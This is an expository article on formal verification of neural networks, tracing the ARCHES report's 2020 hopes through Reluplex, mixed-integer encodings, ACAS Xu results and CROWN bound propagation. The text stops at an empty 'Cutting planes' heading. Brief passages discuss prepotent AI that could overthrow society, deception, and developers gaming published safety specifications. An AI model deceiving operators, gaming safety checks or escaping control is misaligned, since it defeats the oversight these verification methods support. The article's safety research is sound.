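# Formal verification of machine-learning systems: what the ARCHES report hoped for in 2020 and what was achieved

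## What the 2020 report asked of formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system does what its designers require. Testing checks the system only on the inputs that are run, while a proof covers every input in a stated range. Computer scientists had already proved compilers and an operating-system kernel correct before they began to apply the method in earnest to neural networks in the second half of the 2010s. Neural networks are harder to verify because their behaviour comes from numerical weights set by a training procedure, not chosen by a person for reasons that a reader could check.

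*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines how twenty-nine directions of technical research, including formal verification, might lower the risk that AI causes human extinction. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which announced the report on 30 May 2020, and David Krueger worked at Mila in Montreal. The report's central concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and in a way that no group of humans could then stop or reverse, even if everyone agreed to try. A system could be prepotent without human-level intelligence; very fast self-replication or great skill at manipulating nations might be enough. Critch and Krueger argued that humans can survive in only a small share of the Earth's possible states, so a prepotent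 system that nobody had taken care to make safe would probably be fatal to humanity. Two of the mistakes they wanted to prevent are therefore releasing a system without recognizing that it is prepotent, and releasing one without recognizing that it is misaligned, which in their usage means that humanity would not survive it.

ARCHES lists formal verification as Direction 3, one of five directions about comprehension, the ability of one human to understand how one AI system works and what it will do. Direction 1, transparency and explainability, covers tools for inspecting a system's internal workings and explaining what its decisions depend on. Direction 2 is calibrated confidence. For example, about 90% of the statements to which a system assigns a probability of about 90% should turn out true. Direction 4 is AI-assisted deliberation, in which software helps people reach decisions they will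 still endorse on reflection. Direction 5 covers models of bounded rationality, which would predict what decisions are too hard for a reasoner with a given amount of computation. Critch and Krueger explained what they hoped for from Direction 3 and why, but they did not rank the directions or forecast that any would succeed. On the report's web page, Critch called it "very far from an authoritative or final statement".

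### The basic terms, on a network of two neurons

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. For a neural network it usually consists of a set of allowed inputs and a set of permitted outputs. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, give the general form, which in lighter notation reads

$$\forall x \in S_{\text{in}}: \quad f(x) \in S_{\text{out}}$$

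where $f$ is the network. Local robustness is the instance that recurs most in this field. Take one input, such as a photograph that the network classifies as a dog, let $S_{\text{in}}$ contain every version of it altered by at most a set amount ε, and require that the answer stay "dog" on all of them. Other requirements fit the same mould. Dvijotham and colleagues mention monotonicity, the demand that an output never fall when an input rises.

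A small network illustrates the remaining terms. It takes one number $x$ and has two neurons, which compute ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$). The ReLU function, max(0, $z$), keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons, which equals the absolute value of $x$. The network answers "near" when the output is below 1.5 and "far" otherwise. At the input $x = 0$ with ε = 1, local robustness requires the answer "near" for every $x$ from −1 to 1. This holds because the output never exceeds 1 in that range. With ε = 2, the requirement fails because the network answers "far" at $x = 1.8$. This input is a counterexample, meaning an allowed input on which the network violates the specification.

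A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification for every allowed input. To save computation, a verifier might bound each neuron separately. For $x$ from −1 to 1, each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. That bound is correct, but it is above 1.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown" even though the specification is true. Separate bounds don't reflect that the two neurons are never positive together. This verifier is sound, because it never reports a false property as proved, but it is not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, finds either a proof or a counterexample for every specification.

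Completeness is easy to get here by splitting into cases. If $x$ is at least 0, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is $x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is $-x$, again at most 1. But each ReLU can be on or off, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that a naive solver may have to check $2^n$ cases for $n$ ReLUs. Most later research on verifiers aims to avoid checking that many cases without falling back on limits as loose as the fast verifier's.

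### The case for proof before deployment

Critch and Krueger wrote that experiments and proofs might both be useful for any safety criterion, and that Direction 3 was about strengthening the proofs. They wanted more than experiments because nobody would want to answer a question like "will this system overthrow human society after it is deployed?" by deploying the system. For a system that could turn out prepotent or misaligned, they judged that relying on tests alone would be unsatisfying and perhaps reckless. They compared this to telling the partners of a venture capital firm that nobody has swindled them yet, instead of giving them a contract.

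Engineers in other fields answer questions of this kind by combining tests with theory. When they build a bridge or a rocket, they test the components and also argue from established physics that the whole will hold. Critch and Krueger give a deliberately simple example: if one force stays below 100 newtons and another below 200, the two together stay below 300. Engineers can use such an argument to work out what they may conclude from their tests. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so that if the bridge might carry more than the stated load, they can see which premise fails.

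The newton example has the same structure as the low-compute verifier's reasoning, because both add two limits to get a limit on the sum. In both, the explicit argument can be valid but too loose to be useful. For example, two forces that pull in opposite directions produce far less than 300 newtons.

The first half of this case, the distrust of tests, has good evidence behind it for neural networks. Researchers often test a network's robustness by running an attack, a program that searches for a small change to the input that changes the network's answer. Dvijotham and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which researchers drew wrong conclusions about a model's robustness because weak attacks had missed failures that stronger ones later found. If testing can mislead about a property as narrow as local robustness, it deserves little trust on a question about society.

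The comparison with bridges gives a strong reason to want formal arguments but rather little reason to expect that anyone can supply them. Physical laws connect a bridge's steel and load to its collapse. A neural network's weights determine exactly how it turns inputs into outputs, so that step is known more precisely than any engineer knows a steel beam. But no such laws connect the outputs to their effects on people and institutions, and the question about overthrowing society is about those effects.

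Critch and Krueger expected that, as AI systems grew more powerful, people and institutions concerned with risk would look for arguments as rigorous as a bridge builder's before deployment. They also expected growing demand for tools that generate formal assessments "of software and its interaction with the real world". They noted that some would say social media should already have gone through such an assessment, given its possible influence on elections. Their forecast depended on people's behavior, so it could fail even if the mathematics succeeded.

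### The work that made it look feasible

Critch and Krueger cited a handful of papers from 2014 to 2018 as evidence of tractability. The papers fall into three groups.

Some researchers used exact solvers. Katz and colleagues had extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLUs, and proved properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, with 300 ReLUs each. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) expressed the question of whether any allowed input could produce a given output as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They wrote that, with few exceptions, no methodology existed for verifying systems based on neural networks, and they valued reachability analysis as a way to identify simple errors. Akintunde and colleagues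 (2018) then extended reachability analysis to a network acting in an environment, a small step towards the "interaction with the real world" that Critch and Krueger had in mind.

Dvijotham and colleagues computed an upper limit on the largest violation of a specification over all allowed inputs. If the limit is below zero, this proves that no allowed input violates the specification. Finding the exact largest violation is NP-hard, roughly meaning that no known algorithm avoids enormous running times on the worst instances, but their limit is valid even if the computation stops early. They acknowledged that the method is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a specification that holds. They tried it on classifiers of handwritten digits and of small colour photographs.

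The third group concerned software. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, built a training system called Certigrad with a machine-checked proof that the gradients it samples, which guide training, are correct on average. They used Lean, an existing interactive proof assistant in which a person directs the proof and the machine checks it. Critch and Krueger, not quite accurately, credited them with developing an "automated proof assistant". The difference matters for judging feasibility because every new proof in an interactive assistant requires expert labour. The theorem rules out a class of bugs in the training code but does not establish what the trained model will do.

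A machine-checked proof about software is reliable only if the trusted computing base is correct. This base is the software and hardware the proof depends on, including the compiler that turns the verified program into machine instructions. Critch and Krueger cited Kumar and colleagues (2018) for the claim that the base can be very small if programmers adjust how they work. They named two systems that already allowed this, CakeML and Œuf, both of which are compilers with their own correctness proofs.

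*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, which first appeared in 2018, reported that methods based on constraint solving could not scale to state-of-the-art networks, and that methods based on over-approximation, such as the verifier above that takes little compute, could not produce tight limits. The verification papers showed that people could prove things about neural networks, but the networks were small and the properties were ones that a researcher could write as inequalities between numbers.

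### Specifications on the scale of a society

Nobody can write "this system will not overthrow society" as inequalities on a network's outputs. Critch and Krueger acknowledged this in one sentence, writing that verification might need input from many other research directions to specify safety criteria on a societal scale. They named Direction 7 (inferring what humans believe), Direction 8 (mathematical models of human cognition) and Direction 13 (rigorous models of coordination among several AI systems).

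Critch and Krueger did not spell out the connection, but it is easy to infer. A specification that forbids a system to deceive its operator refers to the operator's beliefs, so those beliefs must first be defined mathematically. One that forbids manipulation needs an account of how people normally form judgements with limited attention and memory. A guarantee about many systems at once needs definitions of the messages they exchange and the norms they follow. On this last subject, Critch and Krueger found no existing work with a rigorous theory of how coordination should work.

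Two other passages in the report make the gap look wider. In a footnote to the definition of misaligned AI, Critch and Krueger ask whether a system A "brought about" a disaster if it built a system B that then made the Earth unsurvivable. They leave the question open, but any scientific claim that a system will not bring about such conditions requires a definition of that phrase. They also warn, in discussing Directions 7 and 8, that a detailed model of what people believe and how they think can be used to deceive them, and might even help make a system prepotent. Some of the information that would go into a safety specification would therefore be dangerous to produce.

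### The argument for keeping some specifications secret

ARCHES discusses the side effects of each research direction, and for formal verification it warns against publishing too many of the specifications. A developer who trains a classifier sets some data aside, because accuracy on the training data overstates how well the classifier will do on new cases. Critch and Krueger argued that developers who have every formal specification throughout the design of an AI system can similarly repair exactly the faults that the verifier catches and miss the rest. The verifier's approval is then weaker evidence of how careful and insightful they were. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people aim at it. For applications with very high stakes, they concluded that developers should never see certain criteria, which should be used only for the final decision about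 deployment. Under Direction 8 they extended the idea to human models, suggesting that an independent testing institution could keep precise models private and use them in simulated safety tests that companies would be unable to game.

The parallel is imperfect because a proved specification holds for the network even if its developers aimed to satisfy it, whereas a classifier that has memorized its training data may fail on the next example. The overfitting that Critch and Krueger feared can occur only when a system satisfies every published specification but violates a requirement that nobody wrote down. Their argument is therefore stronger when the published list is less complete, and it is very strong for societal safety, given the previous section of their report.

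Secrecy also creates a practical obstacle, because developers can hardly train a network towards a specification they have never seen. Some of the early successes came from training a network so that a verifier could handle it, an approach that Dvijotham and colleagues describe in earlier work and distinguish from their own. Without such training, an incomplete verifier may well return "unknown" when checking a network against a secret specification, which gives the person deciding about deployment no basis for a decision. Secrecy also keeps outside experts from finding errors in the specification.

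### Four hopes that can be checked

Direction 3 contains four separate hopes, and it is easy to mistake progress on one for progress on another. For example, a verifier might handle a very large network but prove only something trivial about it.

1. Verifiers would scale. Critch and Krueger called advances in scalable verification of deep networks "potentially very valuable" because so many AI systems contain such networks. The thing to look for is the size of the largest networks with a proof, compared with the size of the networks in use at the time.
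2. Specifications would come to express what matters for safety. Local robustness is a start, but it is a long way from there to a statement about deception or loss of control, and the measure is how much of that distance anyone has covered in mathematics that a verifier can accept.
3. The trusted computing base would stay small. Here one can list what a given proof takes for granted, from the compiler to the arithmetic of the chip, and ask whether errors have turned up in it.
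4. Proofs would count in decisions about deployment. This is the forecast about institutions, and the plainest sign of its coming true would be a developer or regulator who held back a powerful system because the formal argument for its safety was missing or had failed.

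## Exact verification by constraint solving

The most direct way to build a complete verifier is to have it search for a counterexample. The program combines the network's equations with the negation of the property and looks for an input that satisfies them all. If it rules out every possible input, it has proved the property.

### A network as a list of constraints

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

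$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The property is $y \le 2.5$. To look for a counterexample, a solver keeps the limits on the inputs and the three equations, and adds the constraint $y \ge 2.5$. (This includes 2.5 itself, but if $y$ can't even reach 2.5, it certainly can't exceed it.)

All of these constraints are linear except the two ReLUs, and standard algorithms solve large systems of linear constraints quickly. A ReLU becomes linear as well once the solver assumes that the neuron is on (its input is at least 0) or off (its input is at most 0). Two neurons give four cases, and each case is an ordinary linear problem:

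| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs in this case | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 \ge -x_2$ | $y = 2x_1$ | 2, at $x_1 = 1$ |
| on | off | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_1 \ge -x_2$ | $y = x_1 + x_2$ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 \le -x_2$ | $y = x_1 - x_2$ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_1 \le -x_2$ | $y = 0$ | 0 |

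The true maximum is 2, so the property holds. If the property were $y \le 1.5$, the first case would give a counterexample such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where the output is 2.

Both neurons here are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be positive or negative within the allowed ranges of $x_1$ and $x_2$. A naive solver may have to check $2^n$ cases, where $n$ is the number of unstable neurons. With 300 unstable neurons, that is about $10^{90}$ cases. If $x_1$ lay between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.2 and 0.2, both neurons would always be on, and the solver would need to solve only one linear problem.

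The difficulty of verifying a property depends heavily on how large a region of inputs it covers. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness on one of their aircraft networks. At one test point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by at most 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

### Reluplex: repair first, split when repair fails

The linear algorithm that Reluplex extends is the simplex method, which keeps a trial value for every variable and adjusts the values that lie outside their permitted ranges, while the equations stay true throughout. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the value coming in and one for the value going out, and allows them to disagree for a while. The search runs as follows:

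1. Set every variable to zero.
2. If a variable is outside its range, move it inside and recompute the variables that depend on it. If the variable is itself computed from others, first rearrange the equations so that one of those others depends on it instead. This rearrangement is a "pivot".
3. If every variable is in range but some neuron's two values disagree, change one of them to match the other. This may push another variable out of range, in which case go back to step 2.
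4. If the same neuron has already needed five repairs, split on it. Solve the problem once with the neuron on and once with it off.
5. Stop with a counterexample if every range and every ReLU holds. Close the current branch if a variable is out of range and nothing it depends on can move to bring it back. If every branch closes, the property is true.

Katz and colleagues work through an example on a network with the same equations as the absolute-value network in the previous section. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0, which is too low for the output, so the solver raises the output to 0.5. One of the two neurons has to supply that 0.5, and the solver picks the first. This neuron's incoming value is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5 to match. That value has to equal the network's input, so the input also becomes 0.5.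 The second neuron then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found a valid input without having to split.

In the example with $y \ge 2.5$, no sequence of repairs can succeed, so the solver has to split. With the first neuron off, $y$ equals $h_2$, which is at most 2, so the solver closes this branch without splitting on the second neuron. With the first neuron on, it splits on the second neuron and closes both halves, having examined three cases instead of four.

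The saving is much larger on a real network. Reluplex keeps deriving tighter limits on its variables, and a tighter limit can show that a neuron is always on or always off in the current branch. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons determined the state of all the others. When two limits contradict each other, the solver also checks which split caused the contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused it, the solver can undo the last three without exploring their alternatives.

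The Reluplex paper compared its solver with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per question. All eight questions had a solution. Reluplex answered all of them, the slowest in 93 seconds. Of the other five solvers, the best answered three questions and two answered none.

The program is less exact than the method, however, because it rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this raises confidence in the answers but does not guarantee soundness.

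*The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Katz and a larger team, introduced Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou keeps the cycle of repairs and splits but accepts other functions made of straight pieces, such as the maximum of several values, which many image classifiers use. It also tightens limits by analyzing the network layer by layer, and it can divide one question into parts and solve them in parallel. These changes make the method faster and more widely applicable, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

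### The mixed-integer encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming solvers can do the same search without any special treatment of ReLUs. They are mature commercial products because airlines and factories use them for scheduling.

Suppose a neuron receives $z$ and gives out $h$, and that $z$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The encoding adds one variable $d$, which has to be 0 or 1:

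$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,d, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - d), \qquad d \in \{0, 1\}$$

If $d = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h = z$, so the neuron is on. If $d = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$, so the neuron is off. A stable neuron doesn't need this variable, because the limits already show which case applies.

The solver starts by letting every $d$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the question into an easy linear problem. The solution is a valid upper limit on the output, but usually too high. In the example, where both incoming values lie between −2 and 2, the limit is 3. Since 3 is above 2.5, the solver has to fix some $d$ at 0 and then at 1, as Reluplex has to split.

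That first answer depends on how tight $l$ and $u$ are, and rises from 3 to 1,001 if they are −1,000 and 1,000. Katz and colleagues used a very large constant in place of $l$ and $u$ when they tested the commercial solver Gurobi. It answered three questions in about a second each and timed out on every question that required splitting. I suspect the loose constant partly explains the timeouts, so the comparison probably understates what the encoding can do.

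Later verifiers compute tight limits before solving. α,β-CROWN mainly uses bound propagation (explained in the next section), but it still uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks after computing tight limits for them (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Lomuscio and Maganti's reachability analysis uses this kind of encoding. Akintunde and colleagues extended it to a network acting in an environment, where the output at one moment affects the input at the next. To cover ten steps, the program needs ten linked copies of the network, so it can have ten times as many 0/1 variables. It also needs linear constraints that describe the environment's response, which an engineer can write approximately for a simple machine.

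### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

A solver that only splits can waste time finding the same contradiction in many branches. NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, avoids this with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles over true/false variables. According to Kaulen and colleagues, one part of NeuralSAT handles the true/false choices, and the other uses approximations of the network to check whether a set of choices is impossible.

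For a ReLU network, NeuralSAT chooses whether some of the neurons are on or off, works out what follows, and checks whether any input could still violate the property. If none could, it identifies the choices responsible and records a clause, a rule that forbids that combination from then on.

In the example, suppose the solver first assumes neuron 1 is off. The output is then at most 2, which contradicts $y \ge 2.5$, so the solver records "neuron 1 is on". The same reasoning gives "neuron 2 is on". The only remaining case, in which $y = 2x_1$, also fails. On a network with 300 unstable neurons, a clause that forbids one combination of states for two neurons removes a quarter of all the on/off patterns, while a clause that forbids one combination for twenty neurons removes less than a millionth. The technique therefore helps most when a few neurons are enough to cause a contradiction.

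### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues showed how to turn the 3-SAT problem into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three conditions joined by "or", such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause. No known algorithm does this efficiently for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

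For the translation, let each input $x_i$ run from 0 to 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes a single neuron:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - x_A - (1 - x_B) - x_C\big)$$

If at least one option holds, the bracket is 0 or less and the neuron gives 0. If all three fail, the neuron gives 1. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' values, so it equals 1 exactly when the variables' values satisfy every clause.

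The network also has to rule out inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Two more neurons per variable can do this:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_i) - 2\,\text{ReLU}\big(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

This expression is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere in between. The second output is the sum of these expressions. Finding an input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 is then the same as finding a solution to the formula. The network has only one hidden layer, so a verifier that was fast on every such network could also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

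The device Katz and colleagues published to exclude intermediate values does not work as stated, because it allows 0.5. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), and its conclusion that the problem is NP-complete stands. This means that the problem is as hard as 3-SAT and that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. There is generally no such quick check for a claim that no counterexample exists, so some researchers now want verifiers to output proof certificates.

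This result rules out a verifier that is fast on every network, unless 3-SAT turns out to be easy. It does not imply that the networks people train are hard to verify, since training doesn't aim to produce networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. Even networks that do encode them are manageable when the formulas are small. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a test with 100 random formulas of up to 100 variables, translated into networks in this way. Four of the thirteen verifiers answered all 100 correctly.

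The result doesn't show that trained networks are easy to verify either. Difficulty can depend on how a network is written as well as on what it computes. Another test in the 2026 competition uses Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

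The standard test for exact verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. Each network outputs scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest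 score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. For example, property 3 covers an intruder almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching, with both aircraft above a given speed. In that region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex gave these results in 2017:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
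| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
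| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
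| 10. Far intruder, on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. After finding counterexamples to property 2, the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. A proof or counterexample is therefore only as informative as the specification, which can be wrong even for a system with five inputs and well-understood physics.

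The competition now checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues note that the original run times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished. In 2026 each verifier had 116 seconds per instance. Three of them, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. NeuralSAT solved 183. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 instances in under three seconds.

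Some of this gain comes from hardware, because all four of these verifiers ran on machines with a graphics processor, while Reluplex was a proof of concept built on an open-source linear solver. The methods also changed. Marabou was not among the competitors. The three verifiers with perfect results mostly compute fast bounds that hold for whole regions of inputs, and split the problem where those bounds are too loose. On small problems, PyRAT can split the input ranges, which is practical with five inputs. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each input's range just once would give $2^{3072}$ regions.

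## Bound propagation with branch and bound

Bound propagation carries guaranteed upper and lower limits through the network's layers, and it produced the fast bounds behind the perfect aircraft results of 2026. When those limits are too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately.

### From intervals to lines

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation. Every quantity gets a lower and an upper limit, and each operation combines the limits of its inputs. Take the example network from the previous section, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1:

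$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The property is again $y \le 2.5$, and the true maximum is 2. Each ReLU's input lies between −2 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2, and the interval bound is $y \le 4$. This bound is far too high because $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = -1$.

Intervals lose the link between the two neurons because they contain only each neuron's range. Linear bounds keep the link by expressing each neuron's limits in terms of its input. Suppose an unstable ReLU receives a value $z$ between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The ReLU never rises above the straight line between its two end points:

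$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the right-hand side is $z/2 + 1$. Applying this to both neurons gives

$$y \le \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) + \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which lowers the limit from 4 to 3, still too high to prove $y \le 2.5$. Linear bounds do give a definite answer for the absolute-value network from the first section, where separate limits gave an upper bound of 2 and the verifier returned "unknown". With $x$ from −1 to 1, the two lines add up to $(x+1)/2 + (1-x)/2 = 1$, which is the true maximum.

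A verifier also needs a line below the ReLU, and it has a choice:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha z, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Every slope $\alpha$ in this range is valid. A slope of 0 gives the lower limit 0, and a slope of 1 gives the lower limit $z$. The lower line matters when a neuron has a negative weight. An upper limit on $h_1 - h_2$, for example, needs the upper line for $h_1$ and the lower line for $h_2$.

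CROWN, a method from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), applies these lines to networks of any depth. It works backwards from the output:

1. Find $l$ and $u$ for every neuron, one layer at a time from the input side, by running steps 2 to 5 with that neuron in the role of the output.
2. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
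3. For an upper limit, replace each unstable neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative. A stable neuron needs no line, since it equals either $z$ or 0.
4. The result is a weighted sum of the values that enter this layer. Replace each of them with its formula in terms of the previous layer, and collect the terms.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the network's inputs remain.

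The output is now below a linear function of the inputs, $a \cdot x + c$. If each input can differ by at most ε from its value in $x_0$, the largest value of that function is

$$a \cdot x_0 + c + \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$$

Terms such as $x_2$ in the example cancel in step 4. The procedure never calls a linear programming solver. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) notes that the computation required grows only with the square of the number of layers. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, which need different bounding lines.

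### Splitting the cases that the bounds leave open

Since linear bounds give $y \le 3$ in the example, the verifier has to split. It picks an unstable neuron, considers the neuron on and off separately, and bounds both branches:

| Branch | Upper bound on the output | Limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ | 2 | closed |
| First neuron on | $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ | 3 | split on the second neuron |
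| First on, second off | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | closed |
| Both on | $2x_1$ | 2 | closed |

Three branches remain, each with a limit of 2, so the property holds. Exact enumeration would require checking four cases. The difference grows with the size of the network, because when a branch closes after five splits, the verifier can skip every combination of states of the neurons it has not yet split in that branch.

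The number of branches the verifier needs depends on which neurons it splits first. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried two rules for choosing these neurons. BaBSR uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses such estimates to shortlist a few splits, then computes actual bounds for those before choosing one. On one small image classifier, the average time was 226 seconds with BaBSR and 118 seconds with FSB.

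### Tuning the slopes

CROWN chooses each lower slope by a rule that keeps the line close to the ReLU. That rule doesn't take into account what the neuron does to the output. In the example, consider the quantity $h_1 - h_2$, whose true maximum is 2. Its upper bound depends on the slope chosen for the second neuron:

$$h_1 - h_2 \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 - \alpha\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the limit is 2, which is exact, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 3. But over a range from −2 to 2, the area between the line and the ReLU is the same for every slope, so closeness to the ReLU is no reason to prefer 0 over 1.

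α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and chooses them for their effect on the final limit. It computes how the limit would change if each slope changed slightly, moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that tightens the limit, and repeats. This is gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier remains sound even if the search stops early or gets stuck.

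The limits $l$ and $u$ on the hidden neurons also come from linear bounds, and each limit can have its own set of slopes. A network with $L$ layers of $d$ neurons would then have on the order of $L^2d^2$ slopes. Wang and colleagues reduced this to the order of $L^2d$ by sharing slopes among the neurons of a layer. They also proved that, if $l$ and $u$ stay fixed, the best slopes give the same limit as a linear programming solver. If the verifier tunes $l$ and $u as well, it can find a tighter limit than that solver.

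### Carrying the splits as multipliers

In the branch of a split where a neuron is on, its output equals its input $z$, and $z$ is at least 0. Plain CROWN uses only the equality. In the branch of the example where both neurons are on, the output is $2x_1$, and CROWN's lower limit is −2, at $x_1 = -1$. But $x_1$ cannot be negative in this branch, because $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are both at least 0 and add up to $2x_1$.

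β-CROWN brings the missing conditions in through multipliers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which can be any numbers from 0 upwards:

$$y \ge 2x_1 - \beta_1 (x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2 (x_1 - x_2)$$

This is valid because both bracketed quantities are at least 0 in this branch, so subtracting them cannot raise the right-hand side. When both multipliers are 1, everything cancels and the lower limit rises from −2 to 0, the true minimum.

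For a deep network, the multipliers enter at each layer during the backward substitution. As Wang and colleagues show, the substitution still ends in a linear function of the inputs, but its weights $w$ and its constant $k$ now depend on the multipliers. Every allowed input that meets the split conditions satisfies

$$f(x) \ge w(\beta) \cdot x + k(\beta)$$

The verifier takes the smallest value of the right-hand side over all allowed inputs as its lower limit, and looks for multipliers β that make this limit as high as possible. If every multiplier is 0, the limit is the same as CROWN's. The limit is valid for any multipliers that are 0 or greater, so the verifier can tune β together with α by gradient ascent.

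Multipliers also let the verifier detect branches that contain no inputs. Suppose a network has the neurons ReLU($x - 0.5$) and ReLU($-x - 0.5$), which can never both be on. In the branch that assumes both are on, the verifier can add $\beta(x - 0.5) + \beta(-x - 0.5) = -\beta$ to an upper bound. The bound falls without limit as $\beta$ grows, which proves that the branch is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect this, so a complete verifier built on it would need a slow linear programming solver for such branches.

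### Cutting planes

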